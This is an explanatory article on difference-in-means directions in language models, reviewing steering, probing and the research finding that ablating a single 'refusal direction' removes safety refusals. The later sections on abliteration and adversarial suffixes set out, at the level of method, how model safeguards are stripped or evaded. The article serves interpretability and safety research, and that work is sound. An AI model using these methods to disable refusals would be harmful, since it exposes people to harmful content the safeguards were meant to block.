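# Difference-in-Means Directions and the Refusal Direction in Language Models

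## What a difference-in-means direction is

A difference-in-means direction is the vector researchers get by running a language model on two sets of prompts, averaging its internal state over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. They can use it to help detect a concept in text the model is processing, or to push the model toward or away from that concept as it runs. The best-known application concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. In each model, they found one such direction that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests.

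### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers typically several thousand long. Each layer then computes two updates for every token and adds them to that token's vector. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second block, the multi-layer perceptron, computes an update from what has accumulated at that position. Because the layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus the sum of all updates so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation,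 written x below.

The rest of the method depends on this additive design. A researcher can add a vector to the same sum as the model's own updates, and every later layer takes the total as its input.

A newly pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Chat software wraps each request in a fixed template, whose closing tokens come between the request and the answer. Activations at those tokens can depend on the whole request, so they are a natural place to look for what determines whether the model answers or refuses.

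### The idea that concepts are directions

Individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, so looking for one number in the list for each concept mostly fails. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts this way.

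The linear representation hypothesis probably owes part of its appeal to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If that pattern holds generally, adding the same vector to any male word gives its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two open-weight models, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak version has many supporting cases, but it is hard to falsify, and finding a direction for one concept in one model does not show that there is one for another concept or in another model.

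Even the way a researcher phrases the concept can matter. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers tested it with linear probes, which are directions that detect a concept when one projects activations onto them. Probes for black against white pieces were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, which seems about right on this evidence.

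The subtraction does not depend on the hypothesis. Any two sets of prompts have a mean difference, even two sets drawn at random, so experiments are needed to test whether the resulting vector corresponds to anything the model uses.

### The definition and the three operations

Take a set A of prompts that have some property and a contrasting set B that lack it. Fix one layer and one token position, and collect the activation x for every prompt. Then

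r = (mean of x over A) − (mean of x over B)

is the difference-in-means direction. Its length, |r|, is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector u = r / |r|, which keeps the direction and drops the size. Every layer and token position has its own r, so a study has to choose among many candidates.

Reading an activation x means taking the dot product u · x, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the projection of x onto u, a single number that measures how far x extends along the direction. Comparing this number with a threshold gives a linear probe.

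Steering replaces x with x + r. Researchers often multiply r by a chosen factor first, and a negative factor pushes the other way.

Directional ablation replaces x with x − (u · x)u, which removes the component along u and leaves the rest of x unchanged. The amount subtracted varies between activations so that they all end with a projection of zero onto u, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

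Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (2, 1), so the difference is r = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing r by 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8).

| Prompt | Activation x | Projection u · x | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 6) | 7.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
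| Harmful | (6, 4) | 6.8 | (1.92, −1.44) |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Harmless | (3, 0) | 1.8 | (1.92, −1.44) |

The class means project to 7 and 2. Their midpoint, 4.5, separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones without error. Adding r to the harmless activation (1, 2) gives (4, 6), which is one of the harmful activations. Ablating (4, 6) subtracts 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.32, 5.76) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24), whose projection is 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.

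After ablation, each harmful prompt lands on the same point as a harmless one, so any later computation gives the same result for both. This happens because the numbers are idealised so that each harmful activation equals a harmless one plus r. Im and Li (2025) use a similar idealised case to introduce the method in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, and they caution that on real data the average shift may not be the best shift for every example. The toy model also exaggerates how much ablation destroys, because ablation removes one of two dimensions here but only one of several thousand in a real model.

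Ablation sets every projection along u to zero, which is below the harmless prompts' average of 2 in the example. It therefore removes the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along u, but it doesn't turn harmful activations into typical harmless ones.

### Truth, sycophancy and other early targets

Several groups developed versions of this technique around 2023. Alexander Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, with the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, but the effect was inconsistent across behaviours. Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted the activations of a model's attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, along the line between the average activations for true and false answers.

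Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, then studied the mean difference systematically. They wrote sets of true and false statements about which city is in which country, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means in English, and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, probes built only from the number comparisons classified the Spanish translation statements as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Shared vocabulary can hardly explain this, since the two sets have almost no words in common. The mean difference did about as well as more elaborate probes.

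The mean difference worked better than logistic regression, the standard way of training a linear classifier, for intervention. Marks and Tegmark computed a truth direction from the statements about cities with each method, added it to the model's activations on false statements about translation, and measured how far the model moved toward labelling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two classified the statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark report that the mean difference did better in seven of eight conditions. Its advantage on the same test was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, 0.58 against 0.55. The smaller model's results still show that a direction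 can detect a concept well but have little effect on how the model uses that concept.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) turned the mean difference into a general steering method. The method uses multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of each option, and the method records the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the paired activations over many questions, which cancels whatever the two prompts in a pair share, including the question's topic and wording. The method then adds or subtracts this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

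The effect on Llama 2 13B Chat was measured as the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to build the vector. For refusal, it was 0.78 with no steering, 0.86 after adding the vector and 0.56 after subtracting it. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification, the figures were 0.57, 0.83 and 0.45. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, changed little, with figures of 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, and adding the vector slightly lowered it when it should have raised it. Larger multipliers also degraded the quality of free-form text, which limits how strongly the model can be steered.

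The same vectors can also be used to read a model's activations. Panickssery and colleagues projected the activation at each token of a reply onto the refusal vector and found positive values at phrases such as "I cannot help" and negative values where the reply named the forbidden act. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* later applied the same kind of contrast to sycophancy and to a tendency to make up facts.

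### Why the choice of contrast sets matters

If an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, then the difference in means is a weighted sum of those same directions. Each feature's weight is the difference between its average strength in A and in B, so the sum can include features the researcher did not intend to capture. A feature with the same average strength in both sets cancels out, however much it varies from prompt to prompt.

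In the toy example, suppose that the first coordinate tracked prompt length and the second tracked harm. Then r = (3, 4) would mix three parts length with four parts harm. The arithmetic would be the same, the midpoint would still separate the classes perfectly, and the researcher would probably still call r the harm direction. That name is an interpretation that only further tests can support.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced this kind of contamination on purpose. For ten concepts, they built one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Their direction was a close variant of the mean difference, the average for the target concept minus the average of all the class averages. On the skewed data, its cosine similarity with the topic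 direction was 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. When they removed the topic component from the skewed direction, the score rose to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic caused the loss. These figures illustrate the mechanism more than they estimate the size of the problem in ordinary datasets, because a 90% skew is extreme and the researchers ran the test to motivate their own correction.

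Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from text that had nothing to do with truth and differed only in whether the last word was a likely or an unlikely continuation. When added to false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction scored 0.70 on the same scale, close to the 0.77 of the truth direction built from statements about cities. They suggest this is because true translations are also probable text, with a correlation of 0.95 on that test set. Probability is not a complete explanation, since probes built from the likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable. Still, a successful intervention is weaker evidence than it seems that a direction represents the concept it is named after, because a correlated concept can produce the same change in output.

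Close pairs, like those of Panickssery and colleagues, reduce unrelated differences but don't eliminate them. Each of their pairs still differs in the answer letter, and activations at that position always cluster by letter. The letter's effect averages out only if the answer showing the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B".

The usual contrast for refusal is less controlled. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from collections built for safety testing and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the two sets may differ in style as well as in harm. The model also refuses most of the harmful instructions and answers most of the harmless ones, so the resulting direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, the upcoming refusal, or a mix of the two. Panickssery and colleagues compute their vector by contrasting two answers to the same question,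 which holds the request fixed. Both are called refusal directions, but they are not necessarily the same direction.

Careful matching reduces these problems but does not remove them, because researchers can balance only the differences they have thought of. In its 2023 analysis of the method, the research group EleutherAI starts from this limitation, assuming that the labels may be noisy and that the model may rely on a concept that only correlates with the one the researcher had in mind.

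## Why the mean difference works: proofs and comparative tests

In a 2023 EleutherAI analysis, Nora Belrose gave a short proof that the mean difference is the safest direction to add to a model's activations when the researcher doesn't know exactly how the model reads the concept.

### The guarantee for steering

Suppose the later layers read the concept from an activation x through a linear predictor with score w · x + b, where the researcher knows neither the weight vector w nor the constant b. Belrose assumes only that this predictor has a lower average loss on the researcher's labels than a predictor that gives every prompt the same score. The loss can be any convex function that never rises as the score moves toward the correct label, such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

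The first theorem is that every such predictor has w · r > 0, where r is the mean difference. Suppose instead that w · r ≤ 0. Then prompts with the concept score no higher on average than prompts without it. Replacing each prompt's score with the average for its class can't raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't lower the scores of prompts with the concept or raise the scores of the others, so again the loss can't go up. Every prompt now has the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

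Steering by an amount a > 0 along a unit vector u changes the predictor's score by a(w · u). If u points along r, the change is positive for every predictor that satisfies the assumption. No other direction has this property, because any w with w · r > 0 beats a constant guess once it has a suitable scale and constant. For example, suppose r = (1, 0) and a researcher adds (1, 1) instead. A predictor with w = (1, −2) satisfies the condition, since w · r = 1, but adding (1, 1) lowers its score, since w · (1, 1) = 1 − 2 = −1.

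The proof guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. The model's w could be almost at right angles to r, in which case adding r would have almost no effect. A researcher who knew w would add w instead. The proof also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, with the same w for every prompt, which is the more doubtful of its two assumptions.

### Erasing a binary concept

The same reasoning applies to removing a concept. If the two classes have equal means, then r = 0 and w · r = 0 for every w, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess. If the means differ, r itself does at a suitable scale. Removing the mean difference is therefore necessary and sufficient to hide a two-way concept from linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues proved this in *LEACE* (2023) and derived the edit that achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Directional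 ablation along r also makes the means equal, but it generally changes the activations more.

If the researcher knows every example's label, the smallest edit is a shift. EleutherAI showed in a follow-up that, with classes of equal size, this edit subtracts r/2 from each example that has the concept and adds r/2 to each one that lacks it. Because the edit depends on the label, it can leave traces of the label in the data. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

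Hiding a concept from linear classifiers also does not necessarily remove all information about it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means do not make every linear score useless for ranking examples. Suppose every prompt without the concept scores 0, while 90% of prompts with it score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but a prompt with the concept outranks one without it 90% of the time. The theorem still holds, because a convex loss penalises the rare −9 heavily. But a model's later layers are not linear classifiers, so they may be able to use the remaining differences.

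### Recovering a constant shift

Im and Li justify the mean difference without any assumption about how the model reads a concept. They take pairs of activations, a positive one showing a behaviour and a negative one showing its opposite, and look for the single vector that, when added to every negative activation, minimizes the average squared distance to the positive ones they are paired with. That vector is the average of the paired differences, just as the mean of a list is the number with the smallest average squared distance to its entries. If every pair differs by the same vector, the average equals that vector.

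Principal component analysis, a common alternative, finds the direction along which data vary most. In activations, that direction might reflect the topic of the prompt, and it can be almost at right angles to the direction for the behaviour. When applied to the paired differences, the method cannot identify a direction in the ideal case, where all the differences are identical and so have no variance.

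In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference did best on all seven behaviours. For refusal, the average probability of the matching answer was 87.5% with the mean difference, 79.2% with a vector from a trained classifier and 64.5% with the principal component of the differences. Some of the gap between the mean difference and the principal component may come from vector length, since Im and Li scaled the principal components to length 1 and tried multipliers only up to 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. Their theorem also concerns the position of activations, and an activation can be close to its target without producing the target's behaviour.

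### Why the best detector can be a different direction

The mean difference, r, doesn't account for how activations vary among prompts of the same class. That variation matters for detection because two classes with well-separated averages can still overlap if each is spread widely along the line between them. The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹r, corrects for this using the within-class covariance Σ, a matrix with variances on its diagonal and covariances elsewhere.

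Take r = (1, 0) and

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The classes differ only in the first coordinate, which has a within-class variance of 2. The second coordinate has a variance of 1 and tends to rise and fall with the first. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so the discriminant is (1, −1). Dividing the distance between the class means by the within-class standard deviation gives the separation along each direction:

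| Direction | Distance between means | Standard deviation | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| In between (2, −1) | 2 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| Fisher discriminant (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The second coordinate carries no information about the class by itself, but it shares noise with the first, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it 69% of the time along the mean difference and 76% along the discriminant. This percentage is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 50% is chance.

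Multiplying the discriminant, (1, −1), by the covariance gives back the mean difference, (1, 0). The discriminant measures the concept better, while the mean difference is how activations change when the concept changes. Adding (1, −1) would lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. The LEACE edit uses (1, −1) to measure how much to remove, then removes it along (1, 0). With classes of equal size, its average squared change in this example is 1.25, compared with 2.25 for replacing the first coordinate with its overall average.

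Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the two directions coincide when the within-class spread is the same in every direction. They also point out that the mean difference misses any concept that changes the variance of activations but not their average.

None of this shows which direction steers better. If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a push of length 1 has an effect of 1 along the mean difference and 0.71 along the discriminant. If they respond to the first coordinate minus the second, the same pushes have effects of 1 and 1.41. Some researchers steer along the discriminant, as in *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), so the question needs experiments.

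### Detection and steering on the same scale

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports the most careful comparison. Earlier studies mostly compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions between the two, (Σ + λI)⁻¹r, for varying values of λ, where I is the identity matrix. In the example above, λ = 0 gives the discriminant (1, −1), λ = 1 gives the direction (2, −1), and the direction approaches (1, 0) as λ grows.

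They ran this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using true and false answers to questions for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. They measured detection by AUROC on held-out examples, and steering by how far each direction moved the model toward true answers over false ones, or toward positive words over negative ones. Stronger steering disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at the same size of side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

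Detection worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was about 10 to 300 times larger, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. This is mostly because the two directions were poorly aligned, with a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 across the two concepts. With the side effect held fixed, the push along the first direction could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, too little to make up for the poor alignment.

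Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detecting directions did. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer toward truth at all.

This does not make the mean difference the best steering direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference in all three models. Much of that advantage seems to come from computing the directions on the first 120 words of each review but steering on prompts with only 24 words and a closing phrase. With matched texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, matching the texts gave the intermediate direction a new advantage in Gemma, mainly because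 the mean difference became weaker.

There is good evidence that the best probe is not necessarily the best steering vector. The evidence is much weaker on exactly where the best steering direction lies between the mean difference and the discriminant. The study's steering comparisons cover only two concepts, and it had fewer examples than dimensions, so it could only approximate the true discriminant.

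### A benchmark with 500 concepts

Results from a few concepts may not hold for others. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, using 144 training examples per concept. It took the concepts from the published labels of a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. To score steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

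| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The mean difference and the trained probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Marks and Tegmark saw the same pattern with truth in their smaller model. Both methods were far less effective at steering than asking the model to include the concept or using LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights.

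The detection result is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Many of these concepts show up directly in vocabulary, which probably left little for a covariance correction to improve. That may be why the mean difference matched the probe here but scored well below the best detector in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders had scored low largely because their features were poorly labelled, a possibility Wu and colleagues had also raised. They relabelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. For tags from several forums, the features then steered about as well as the LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

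This is good evidence that some sparse autoencoder features steer well, but it doesn't directly show that they steer better than the mean difference. Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that the autoencoder represented well and took the mean difference's score from the original benchmark, which used other concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so those labels may be easier.

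### When steering vectors fail

Averages over many prompts can hide failures on individual ones. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the method of Panickssery and colleagues on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The average effect was positive, but steering made the intended answer less likely relative to its alternative on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviours to 50% for the least reliable.

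If the model's final answer on these behaviours were a single linear function of the steered activation, adding a fixed vector would change the score by the same amount on every prompt, and all the answers would move in the same direction. The mixed results mean that it is not, so Belrose's guarantee does not apply to the final answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) likewise attributes the unreliability to behaviours that a single linear direction approximates badly.

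Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because with 200 or more training examples, vectors from different random samples had cosine similarities above 0.99. Braun and colleagues also tried seven formats for the training prompts. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, although all seven formats worked about equally well on average. Quite different vectors can therefore produce similar behaviour, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as the model's unique representation of a concept.

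Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. One is how closely the paired differences align with their average, and the other is how well the two classes separate along the mean difference, which is the quantity that was 0.71 in the example. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that measures of separation also predict steering success across several model families, after controlling for confounding factors. Researchers can compute both measurements before steering, and they are more useful for anticipating unreliable steering than the accuracy of a trained probe, which may rely on a different direction.

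How well a direction steers a model also depends on how directly it affects the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the model's final conversion of activations into token scores as approximately linear, and uses this approximation to measure how accessible a concept is at an intermediate layer. This measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across concepts in five models. So a linear approximation can predict which concepts will steer well, even though it fails on many individual prompts.

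A vector that works on prompts like its training data may still fail elsewhere. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that elicit a particular style. The vectors often produced much less of the intended trait when applied to summarising text and writing emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent, and none of the methods for combining them avoided this trade-off.

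## The 2024 refusal experiments and the altered models that followed

Refusal proved much easier to control than many other behaviours, for which steering vectors fail on a large share of individual prompts. When Arditi and colleagues ablated one direction in Meta's Llama-3 8B chat model, the share of harmful requests that drew a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%.

### How the experiment worked

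The 13 chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The Gemma and Llama models learned to refuse through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, while the Qwen and Yi models learned from example answers. A result that holds in all 13 is therefore unlikely to depend on one training method.

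For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared mean differences from many points in the network. They tested each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that they had not used to compute it. Among those that barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, they kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Because they chose the best of many candidates, some of its success on those 64 prompts could be luck, so the main tests used 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 new harmless instructions.

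Because each direction was selected by a search, the experiments show only that each model has at least one mean difference that controls refusal. A mean difference taken from an arbitrary point in the network may not control it.

### Testing for necessity and sufficiency

Harmful prompts could have high projections onto a direction that is only a by-product and that the model never uses. Interventions can rule this out. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal. If the model stops refusing once its activations have no component along the direction, refusal depended on that component. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient. If the model refuses a harmless request once the vector is added, the vector can cause refusal without any harmful content in the prompt.

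Ablating a direction and adding it are both needed as tests because either result alone can mislead. If a model needed some direction to write coherent sentences at all, ablating it would end refusals along with all other coherent text, but adding it would not produce any refusals. In a model with two independent routes to refusal, adding a vector along either route would trigger a refusal, but ablating one would leave the other working.

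Arditi and colleagues found that, in all 13 models, ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

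Any disturbance to the model might also reduce refusals. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, tested this on a small Qwen model by repeating each intervention with a random direction. Ablating the fitted direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 1.00 to 0.00, while ablating the random one left it at 1.00. On harmless prompts, the rate was 0.16 with no intervention, 0.84 after adding the fitted vector and 0.09 after adding a random vector of the same length. The control is more informative for addition than for ablation, because activations usually have only a small component along a random direction and removing it changes little. A harder test of ablation would use a direction that separates two unrelated topics.

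The ablated Llama-3 8B repeated a refusal sentence word for word when Arditi and colleagues asked it to, so ablation doesn't seem to work only by blocking stock phrases such as "I cannot". When they asked which of five requests it would reject, it picked the same three as the original model, though its reasons made little sense. These are single examples, but they suggest that the model could still describe its old policy after it had stopped following it.

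Some evidence suggests that the direction also matters when nobody edits the activations. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent gibberish that gets a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues took one such suffix for Qwen 1.8B and ran 128 harmful requests with the suffix, with random text of the same length, and with nothing added. Activations stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when the requests had random text or nothing added, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

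An automated search had produced this suffix by looking for text that makes the model answer harmful requests. The search did not use the refusal direction, so the suffix's suppression of that direction is a useful independent check, although it covers only one suffix in one small model.

### Why refusal needed two scores

The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classifies as safe. Arditi and colleagues used both because each misses cases that the other catches. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B answered that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. An ablated Qwen 72B opened one answer with a refusal phrase and then gave harmful content.

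The results for Llama-3 8B also include subtracting the vector and fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, for comparison. The last column gives the altered model's loss on text that the original model wrote in response to harmless instructions. A higher loss means that the altered model predicts this text less well, so the change disturbed the model more.

| Intervention | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on the model's own text |
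|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.195 |
| Ablating the direction | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| Subtracting the vector | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.273 |

After ablation, only one answer in 100 contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified 15 as safe. At least 14 of those 15 therefore had no refusal phrase. Some may have been corrections like the one about the flat Earth, and others may have been useless attempts to comply. Anyone who looked only at the refusal score would overestimate how much harmful content the ablated model produced.

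### Side effects

Ablation had little effect on most capability tests. Arditi and colleagues tested the models on school and professional exam questions, science questions, arithmetic word problems and common-sense reasoning, and scores fell by less than one percentage point on average. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, as its score on the word problems fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. Yi 34B also lost a little over a percentage point on two tests.

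Unlike the other benchmarks, TruthfulQA showed a drop for all 13 models, of 1.0 to 5.9 points. It asks questions to which many people believe a false answer. Arditi and colleagues suggest that scores fell because its topics, which include conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, are close to what chat models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated version offered possible motives for a cover-up.

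That example suggests that ablation can also remove a model's tendency to push back. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a 2026 follow-up, supports this reading. It finds that careful removal of the refusal direction leaves the model's internal knowledge of what is true intact but changes what it states. The loss is only a few points when the model chooses between given answers, but asserted falsehoods rise by twelve points when it writes freely. A common check for side effects, which compares the model's next-token predictions before and after the change, didn't detect this problem. "Little effect on capabilities" is a fair summary of the 2024 tests, but they mostly did not measure what the model says without being asked in open conversation.

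Subtracting the vector suppressed refusal about as well as ablation but disturbed the models more. In the earlier toy example, subtraction moves the average projection of harmful prompts from 7 to 2, where harmless prompts normally lie. But it also moves the harmless average from 2 to −3, far from anything the model normally computes. Ablation moves both averages to 0, a smaller change for the harmless prompts.

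On text that the models had written themselves, ablation raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.068, while subtraction raised it by 0.102 to 0.599. Ablation's advantage was less consistent on other text. For reference answers from the Alpaca dataset, subtraction gave a slightly lower loss than ablation in four of the five Llama models.

### Llama-2 and the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also tested six of the ablated models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, which uses a classifier to judge whether the model carried out the request. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's message.

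| Model after ablation | Complied, default system prompt | Complied, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2 seems to be more responsive than Qwen to system prompts in general. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's describes the model only as a helpful assistant. This difference in wording doesn't seem to explain the gap, because two of the Qwen models still complied with more than 75% of the requests when Arditi and colleagues gave them Llama-2's prompt. Across twelve different system prompts, Llama-2 7B's compliance rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

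With its default system prompt, Llama-2 70B complied with under 5% of the harmful requests even after ablation of its refusal direction, which qualifies the claim that this direction is necessary for refusal. The model presumably had some other way to refuse. It may have followed the prompt's written instruction to be safe, using computations that the ablation left intact. However, this offers little protection against misuse, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the system prompt.

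### What the direction represents, and its origin in base models

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a label for what the vector does, and they acknowledge that the vector could represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name. They call the work an existence proof, meaning it shows that such a direction exists but not how best to find it. They also warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

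Arditi and colleagues compared the refusal direction from each of four chat models with activations in the corresponding base model, which has not yet had chat training and does not normally refuse anything. The base models' activations aligned strongly with the direction on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training probably does not create the direction but connects an existing representation to a new response.

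If this is right, it helps explain why a single direction has so much influence. Training would only have to link an existing signal to refusal, and a single link is easy to break. It also suggests that the direction represents something closer to harmfulness than to refusal, since a base model does not habitually refuse.

I find neither inference secure, because the experiment only measured alignment.

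Nobody intervened on the base models. A direction that partly tracked the style of the prompts would also separate the two sets in a base model. Later studies test more directly whether harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

### Abliteration and the spread of altered models

Anyone who has a model's weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, and the popular name for this is abliteration.

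Altered models are now easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with one of three tags that indicate missing safeguards. Many were still available on the site in November.

This number counts the files people have uploaded and labelled, so it is only a rough measure of abliteration. The tags cover any method of removing refusals, including methods older than abliteration. *What does abliteration actually cost* notes that Hugging Face has had uncensored models since at least 2023, when a developer released one fine-tuned on data without refusals. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so a tag does not prove that a model has stopped refusing or that it still works well. One person may upload the same altered model in several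 formats, while people who alter a model for private use may upload nothing. The count also does not show how many people use these models or what they use them for.

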